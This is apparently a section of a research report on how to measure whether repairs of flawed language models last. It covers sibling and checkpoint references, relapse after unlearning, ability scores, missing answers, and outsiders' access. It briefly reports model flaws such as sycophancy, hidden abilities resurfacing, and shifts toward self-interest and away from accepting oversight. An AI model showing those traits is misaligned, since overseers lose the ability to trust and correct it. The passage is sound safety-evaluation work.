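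An earlier checkpoint is a weaker reference here than a sibling. It has had less training, so it may change more under any new data, and that instability could hide the repaired model's relapse.

Lee and colleagues also propose a way to make repairs last. Training a randomly initialised model to copy an unlearned model's outputs transferred the wanted abilities but not most of the hidden ones. A version that needs less compute adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then trains it to recover its former outputs. At its strongest setting, this version matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. The main experiments removed whole abilities from models of about 100 million parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a habit such as sycophancy in a large assistant.

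### Separate scores for ability and side effects

As with OLMo 2, any of these designs needs a separate comparison of ability against the flawed model, because a repair should keep abilities that the earlier checkpoint lacked. VibeThinker solved 186 of 200 mathematics problems (93.0%) before the repair and 185 (92.5%) afterwards. After a repair with a common RL method, it solved ten fewer problems than before, and its unsafe rate was almost unchanged, at 15.2%.

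With only 200 problems, each of these scores has a standard error of around 2 points, so the successful repair could have lowered performance somewhat more than it seems. Latif and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no adequate test of whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests. Such a test should use the flawed model as its standard too, unless that model already refuses too many harmless requests.

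The same applies when the reference is a sibling. The flawed model may have learned something useful, along with the flaw, from the data that researchers left out of the sibling's training. If the sibling is worse at mathematics than the flawed model, a repaired model that matches the sibling will be worse at mathematics too.

An overall average can also hide the flaw itself. In a preliminary run with seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, self-interest and acceptance of oversight, while the average of all seven did not change. A repair score based on that average would have had almost no shift to measure.

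Researchers can sometimes choose a reference with the same ability instead of correcting for the difference later. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compares how SFT and RL change a model's language. When one method produced a better model, the researchers also picked the checkpoint from the better run whose validation score was closest to the weaker run's. Any remaining difference in language was then less likely to come from a difference in ability. For a repair, one could save checkpoints throughout a sibling run and use the one that best matches the flawed model's ability. This works only if the sibling reaches the flawed model's level, and two models with equal average scores may still be good at different things.

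Missing answers also need a separate count. In the broader audit, VibeThinker produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. If Latif and colleagues had counted every missing answer as safe, the unsafe rate would have been 11.7%. A repair could then appear to improve safety just by making the model fail to finish more often.

### What outsiders can do

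Most developers publish neither their training data nor the checkpoints between stages, which limits the choice of designs:

| Design | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sibling run | The earlier checkpoint, the training data and the training recipe |
| Difference in differences with a borrowed sibling | The earlier checkpoint, and a similar model with published results before and after the stage |
| Drift threshold or placebo | Permission to fine-tune the model |
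| Range of references | At least two suitable checkpoints, or several sibling runs |
| Unrelated model, compared by features | The weights of both models |
| Relapse test | Permission to fine-tune the repaired model and a reference |

Fully open models such as OLMo allow all of these, although few outsiders could afford to repeat pretraining. When a developer releases only the weights of the base model and the final assistant, outsiders can still measure drift, run relapse tests and compare the assistant with unrelated models, but they can't make a true sibling without the training data.

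Access to a fine-tuning service is enough to apply the drift threshold to a commercial model. Chen and colleagues included GPT-4.1 and other OpenAI models this way. A relapse test through such a service also requires the company to offer a version without the flaw, and the company may withdraw old versions. Companies have the checkpoints and data for every design in the table, but outsiders would have to trust their choice of references unless they also published the results for the references they rejected.
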